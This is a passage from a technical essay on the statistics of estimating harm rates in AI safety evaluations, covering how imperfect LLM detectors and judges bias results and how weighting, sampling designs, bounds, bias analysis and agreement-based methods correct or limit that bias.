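| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 500 | 4.35 | 18.4 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 84.35 | – | 400 |

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. People check one flagged output in 4, so each checked flagged output stands for 4 outputs, while each checked unflagged output stands for 18.4. This is inverse-probability weighting, which *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* attributes to Horvitz and Thompson. Design-based supervised learning divides by π in the same way. Without the weights, evaluators would divide 84 harmful outputs by 700 and report a harm rate of 12%, three times the true rate. If they counted only confirmed flags, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does by multiplying by precision,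 they would report 3.2% and leave out the harmful outputs the detector missed.

The estimate is 4% ± 0.9 points. Checking 700 random outputs would give a margin of ±1.2 points with PPI++ and ±1.5 points with human labels alone. If evaluators used the two-part design in both arms, they would estimate an absolute reduction of 16 ± 2.2 points and a relative reduction of 80% ± 5 points.

Harmful outputs that the detector misses make up a fifth of the harmful outputs in the mitigated arm but cause about 70% of the uncertainty from checking. Each one that human checkers find adds 18.4 to the estimated number missed. If they find four, an exact 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 20 to 190. By comparison, the estimate of 320 harmful outputs among the flagged ones has a margin of only ±47.

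Moving checks from one part to the other would hardly help, because 200 and 500 are already close to the best split of 700. But evaluators can divide the unflagged outputs further by the detector's score. Suppose 800 of them have borderline scores and contain 64 of the 80 missed harmful outputs. Checking 250 of those and 250 of the other 8,400 would reduce the margin for missed harm from ±73 outputs to ±50. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid because people check a random sample within each group and weight the groups by size.

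In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine such groups with PPI. They expect the largest gains when the automatic rater is more accurate in some groups than in others. For comparisons in which the errors differ between groups, Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023) propose designs that concentrate the checks on the most informative records, in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*.

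A stronger judge used instead of people to check the unflagged outputs may miss the same harmful ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports ten responses that people labelled harmful although the safety judge had confidently passed them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, and it was the same one. But GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses among uncertain cases. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but they fit the earlier evidence that judges tend to make the same mistakes.

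Even a two-part sample fails when harm is extremely rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the detector flags 9 of them, along with 10 harmless ones. People can easily check all 19 flagged outputs. If they also check 500 unflagged outputs, they have about a 5% chance of finding the one harmful output that the detector missed. The estimate is 0.09% if they don't find it and 0.29% if they do, because it then counts as about 20 outputs. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that chooses which items people should label. On a dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value far too rarely.

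*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to study rare harm. Evaluators draw outputs from a deliberately unsafe model and weight each one by how likely the tested model would have been to produce it. This yields many more harmful outputs, but a language model still labels them, so detector errors remain.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on whether the errors are the same in both arms, how common harm is, and how many outputs people can check.

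| Errors in the two arms | Harm | Human labels | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal, with evidence | Common | Few or many | One shared calibration, for the absolute reduction |
| Nearly equal sensitivity, with evidence | Rare | Few or many | Check flags in both arms and use the precision ratio, for the relative reduction |
| Possibly different | Common | Hundreds per arm | PPI++ with a random sample from each arm |
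| Possibly different | Rare | Hundreds per arm | Two-part sample in each arm |
| Possibly different | Common | Few | PPI++ or human labels alone, for large effects only |
| Possibly different | Rare | Few | Check flags and report only the confirmed harm |

If the detector's error rates are the same in both arms, evaluators can use one shared calibration and label far fewer outputs. In the running example, 1,000 labels give a margin of ±1.8 points for the absolute reduction with a shared calibration, and ±2.8 with PPI++. PPI++ would need about 1,400 labels in each arm to match the shared calibration. But if the false-positive rates differed by 2 points between the arms, the shared estimate would be wrong by 2.6 points, more than its stated margin. Evaluators also have to label outputs from both arms to find out whether the error rates are equal, so a shared calibration mostly reduces labelling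 later, when they reuse it for similar models.

If the errors might differ between arms, PPI++ is the safer default for common harm and the two-part sample for rare harm. With only a few dozen labels per arm, no method can measure a small effect, and Rogan–Gladen is a particularly poor choice. With 48 checked responses per condition, Crayton's corrected interval was 34 points wide. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* makes such estimates more stable by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, but the result depends on that range being right.

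When harm is rare and evaluators can label only a few outputs, they should label flagged ones. Checking a random 100 of the 800 flagged outputs in the mitigated arm would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. It would show that at least about 3.2% of all outputs in that arm are harmful, give or take 0.8 points, but not how many harmful outputs the detector missed.

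## What can be said when the error rates or the true labels are uncertain?

Evaluators who can't label enough outputs to measure a detector's error rates can still work out which true effects would fit the measured harm rates. The simplest way is to repeat the correction with the lowest and highest plausible error rates.

Suppose that in the running example the detector's sensitivity is 0.80, but its specificity could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.97, so its false-positive rate f is between 3% and 8%. If the errors are equal in both arms, the corrected relative reduction is

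(m0 − m1) / (m0 − f)

As shown earlier, the relative reduction ranges from 71% at a specificity of 0.97 to 100% at 0.92, whatever the sensitivity. The table adds the harm rates and the absolute reduction when sensitivity also ranges from 0.70 to 0.90.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Corrected harm rates | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 19.5% and 5.7% | 13.8 points | 71% |
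| 0.97 | 0.70 | 25.4% and 7.5% | 17.9 points | 71% |
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 14.6% and 0% | 14.6 points | 100% |
| 0.92 | 0.70 | 19.4% and 0% | 19.4 points | 100% |

The mitigation therefore prevents between 14 and 19 harmful outputs per 100, which may or may not be all of them. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible values whenever a judge's calibration does not cover the system it is judging.

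### Narrowing the range for false positives

If the detector's error rates are the same for every configuration, f cannot exceed the lowest measured rate, which is 8% here, or about 8.5% after allowing for sampling error. Since f also cannot be below zero, the true relative reduction is between 60% and 100% for any such detector that is better than chance. Testing more configurations can narrow this range. If a third one had a measured rate of 6%, f could be at most 6%, and the first mitigation's relative reduction could be at most 0.12 / 0.14, or 86%.

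Evaluators can also run the detector on outputs they know are harmless. If it flags 25 of 500, the 95% interval for f is about 3.4% to 7.3%, which puts the relative reduction between 72% and 94%. If it flags 100 of 2,000, the relative reduction is between 76% and 86%. Both ranges treat the measured harm rates as exact.

The harmless outputs used to estimate the false positive rate have to resemble those in the evaluation. Bread recipes and plain refusals are easy to collect, but a detector might flag only 0.1% of them while flagging 5% of the harmless answers to dangerous requests. An evaluator who used the lower rate would correct the measured relative reduction from 60% to 60.3% and conclude that false positives hardly matter.

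### How unequal would the errors have to be?

All these ranges assume that the detector's error rates are equal across the conditions being compared. Evaluators can check how much a result depends on that assumption by calculating the tipping point, the difference in error rates that would explain the whole effect.

Suppose the mitigation does nothing, so the true harm rate is 20% in both arms, and the false-positive rate is 5% in both. For the measured rate to fall from 20% to 8%, the detector's sensitivity would have to fall from 0.80 to 0.20. In general, the necessary gap in sensitivity is

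(m0 − m1) / p0

The next table shows the sensitivity in the mitigated arm that would produce the measured 8% for other true effects.

| True relative reduction | True harm rate with the mitigation | Sensitivity needed with the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 15% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 4% | 0.80 |

We can compare these values with the gaps that researchers have found. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was about half as sensitive on Llama 3's outputs as on Llama 2's. If sensitivity halved to 0.40 in the mitigated arm of the running example, the true reduction would still be 57%. If the false-positive rate in that arm also fell to zero, the two changes together would explain the whole measured effect. A change in false positives alone could not, because the detector would still correctly flag 16% of all outputs if the mitigation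 had no effect.

Small effects are much easier to explain away as detector error. If the measured rate fell from 20% to 17% after a mitigation, a 15-point drop in the detector's sensitivity would be enough to explain the change.

Medical researchers use similar calculations. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* uses hazard ratios to compare how quickly these diseases occur in patients with and without a recorded stress disorder. Doctors may not have recorded every stress disorder, so the study calculates how much unrecorded stress in the comparison group would make its results compatible with true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5.

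Evaluators can also allow the errors to differ but set limits on how bad they can be. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive the possible true rates from a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-positive rate:

(m − f_max) / (1 − f_max) ≤ p ≤ m / Se_min

Suppose sensitivity is at least 0.80 and the false-positive rate is at most 5% in each arm. The true harm rate is then between 15.8% and 25% without the mitigation and between 3.2% and 10% with it. Under these assumptions, the mitigation reduces the harm rate by between 37% and 87% in relative terms.

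Chen and colleagues recommend using lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity rather than the point estimates. They applied this to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had labelled as toxic or not. The resulting range for the true toxicity rate was 47% to 74%, which includes the 65% that experts had labelled toxic.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

A range gives its endpoints as much prominence as its middle, although the endpoints may be much less likely. Probabilistic bias analysis addresses this by assigning a probability to each possible error rate. It has three steps:

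1. Choose a distribution for sensitivity and one for specificity.
2. Draw a value from each, correct both harm rates and calculate the effect.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the median effect and the range that contains the middle 95%.

Analysts often use a trapezoidal distribution, which treats a central range of values as equally likely and gives less weight to those on either side. In *Detection of crown-like structures in breast adipose tissue and clinical outcomes*, pathologists looked for these structures in only one tissue section per patient, so they probably missed some cases. The researchers repeated the correction 50,000 times, each time drawing sensitivity from a trapezoidal distribution that ran from 0.45 to 0.80 and was flat from 0.55 to 0.75.

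The table applies the method to the running example, with sensitivity fixed at 0.80. It leaves out sampling error, which analysts can add as another random draw at each step.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Median relative reduction | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All values from 3% to 8% equally likely | 83% | 71% to 99% |
| The same range, with 5% most likely | 81% | 73% to 95% |
| All values from 3% to 8% equally likely, drawn separately for each arm | 83% | 66% to 99% |

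The measured rates are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the assumptions. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for these methods, explains that researchers cannot estimate the error rates from the observed data and usually take them from validation studies. If an evaluator has no such study and guesses the error rates, the result will look just as precise as one based on validation data.

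The method can also give a narrow range that excludes the true value if it assumes equal error rates in both arms when they differ. In the earlier example where the mitigation changes only the style, the true reduction is zero. Drawing one false-positive rate between 3% and 8% for both arms would put the middle 95% of estimated reductions between 36% and 49%. Running the analysis under several assumptions helps reveal this problem. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports one scenario with equal errors and two with unequal errors.

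Some draws give a negative harm rate. This would happen in four draws out of ten if an evaluator drew false-positive rates evenly from 2% to 12%. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans, discards such draws and reports the share that remains. That share is useful because discarding 40% of the draws suggests the assumed distribution was badly chosen.

A Bayesian model handles this more systematically by giving more weight to error rates that fit the data better. Probabilistic bias analysis doesn't reweight the error rates this way, which is why *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls it "semi-Bayesian". According to that study, the two approaches give nearly identical results when the data contain little information about the error rates. *Outcome misclassification*, a textbook chapter, provides code for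 Bayesian models in which the error rates are the same in both groups or differ between them.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Some methods use no reference labels and infer the error rates from how often several detectors agree. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each detector's error rates from them. It uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be harmful, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

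With a single arm, this normally requires at least three detectors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language models to classify code comments, but took its starting values from 400 human labels.

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two detectors are enough if they label two populations with different true rates, such as the two arms of a safety evaluation. The outputs in each arm fall into four groups: those flagged by both detectors, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four groups' shares add up to 100%, so each arm provides three independent numbers. The six numbers from both arms are enough to solve for two harm rates, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates.

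Hui and Walter's method assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both arms. Like the standard form of Dawid and Skene's method, it also assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 0.80 would then both flag 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, of harmful outputs. If they tend to miss the same outputs, they agree more often, and the extra agreement inflates the method's estimates of their accuracy.

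We can calculate the effect using the two detectors from the earlier discussion of labelling only flagged outputs. Each has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and both flag the same 72% of harmful outputs and the same 4% of harmless ones.

| | True value | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with these shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
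| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Harm without the mitigation | 20% | 20% | 21.7% |
| Harm with the mitigation | 4% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 80% | 62% |

With shared errors, the method estimates that there are almost no false positives and leaves the relative reduction close to the uncorrected 60%. The evaluator could not detect this error from the results, because the wrong estimates fit the observed agreement perfectly.

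### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones from several developers therefore may not make the judges' errors independent.

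These percentages don't apply directly to harm detectors. When the only labels are harmful and harmless, two detectors that are both wrong about an output always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same output. Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random.

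The toxicity data from Chen and colleagues are more directly relevant. All three models wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of non-toxic responses, whereas their individual false-positive rates would imply only 0.27% if their errors were independent. They also all missed the same 14.2% of toxic responses, compared with an expected 4.5%. Differences in difficulty between responses could explain much of this overlap, but the methods give wrong results whatever the cause.

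Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information shared errors remove. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was 72% accurate, about the same as the best single judge. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they had access to the correct answers.

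Chen and colleagues prove that, without the independence assumption, agreement between detectors is compatible with any true harm rate from 0% to 100%, because the detectors might respond in exactly the same way to harmful and harmless outputs. Narrowing this range requires outside information about accuracy, such as the minimum sensitivity and specificity used above. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes a more cautious approach to unlabelled data by listing every combination of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those with correlated errors.

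### Separating bias from quality

LLM judges that pick the better of two outputs favour long or well-formatted answers, and many evaluators try to remove this bias statistically. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators cannot separate the bias from real quality using the comparisons alone.

They study a common model in which each answer has a quality score, θ, and a feature, x, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a short one. The chance that the judge prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' values of

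θ + c·x

where c is the size of the judge's bias. Suppose an elaborate answer has a quality of 2 and the bias adds 2 more. The judge will treat it exactly like an elaborate answer with a quality of 4 and no bias. We can make the same exchange for every elaborate answer without changing any predicted result, so more comparisons don't help. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

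Statistical software still produces an estimate, but only because it assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. If elaborate answers really are better, the correction removes some of that advantage. In the experiments, the correction helped when quality and elaboration were weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

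Xu and colleagues describe two solutions. Evaluators can check whether the correction improves agreement with a small set of trusted labels, or show the judge short and elaborate versions of the same content. Because these versions differ in elaboration but not in quality, comparing them reveals the judge's bias. In a safety evaluation, people could add an apology to some outputs from both arms and remove it from others, as long as this doesn't change how harmful the outputs are. In tests of 15 judges, the strongest models showed little or no bias towards elaborate answers, so evaluators should look for a bias before correcting it.

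### Mistakes in the reference labels

Trusted labels can be wrong too. In the toxicity data, individual human raters had sensitivities of 0.79 to 0.86 and specificities of 0.80 to 0.93 when compared with the experts. They were about as error-prone as the detector in the running example and not much more reliable than GPT-4.

Errors in the reference labels affect validation differently depending on whether the detector makes the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers label all 10,000 outputs produced without the mitigation. They wrongly call 200 harmful outputs harmless and 200 harmless outputs harmful, so 96% of their labels are correct. The table shows the detector's error rates when measured against perfect labels, against labels from reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and against labels from reviewers who make mistakes only where the detector does. The last row shows the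 result of correcting both arms with those error rates.

| | Perfect labels | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged, by the reference labels | 1,600 of 2,000 | 1,450 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, by the reference labels | 400 of 8,000 | 550 of 8,000 | 200 of 8,000 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 5% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
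| Agreement | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Corrected relative reduction | 80% | 91% | 69% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes as the detector, they halve its apparent false-positive rate, which makes the correction too weak. If their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it looks worse than it is and the correction is too strong. Having the reviewers label more outputs in the same way would not reduce either problem.

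The detector and the reference labels are likely to share mistakes when another language model supplies the labels, or when reviewers see the detector's verdict before deciding. The BrainScan study tested how much its radiologists' mistakes could have affected its results by trying reference sensitivities of 0.95 to 0.99 and specificities of 0.97 to 0.999. This check is useful, but the study assumed that the radiologists' mistakes did not depend on the software's answers, so it could not show the effect of shared mistakes.

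### When the definition of harm is disputed

Reviewers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, for example about whether faulty malicious code counts as harmful. If a reviewer overlooks the code, a second look should correct the mistake, but more careful labelling won't settle a disagreement about what "harmful" means.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where more than one label is reasonable. Most validation studies force people to choose one label even in these cases. People and language models may choose differently among the reasonable labels, which can make a good judge look bad or a bad one look good. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual validation methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by letting people select every label they found reasonable.

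An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), uses online comments to illustrate the problem. Its data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. If none of the raters who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of those raters would have accepted it, Mistral Small matched on all comments and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 42%. The data cannot show which assumption is right because the raters had no way to indicate that they would accept both answers.

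Even if the detector is perfect, a mitigation's measured effect can depend on how disputed outputs are labeled. This can happen when the mitigation turns many clearly harmful answers into vague or incomplete ones.

| | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful outputs | 1,900 | 100 | – |
| Disputed outputs | 200 | 700 | – |
| Harm rate, disputed outputs excluded | 19% | 1% | 95% |
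| Harm rate, disputed outputs included | 21% | 8% | 62% |

Each reduction is correct under its own definition of harm. A majority vote would hide the disagreement by putting each disputed output into one category, so evaluators should let reviewers mark an output as disputed and should report the effect under both definitions.

Human disagreement about the right answer may also explain some of the shared errors in Kohli's study. A third of its items were drawn from those on which people disagreed most, and the study treated the majority answer among 100 people as correct. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 chose another, and nine judges all agreed with the 45, the study would count nine errors.
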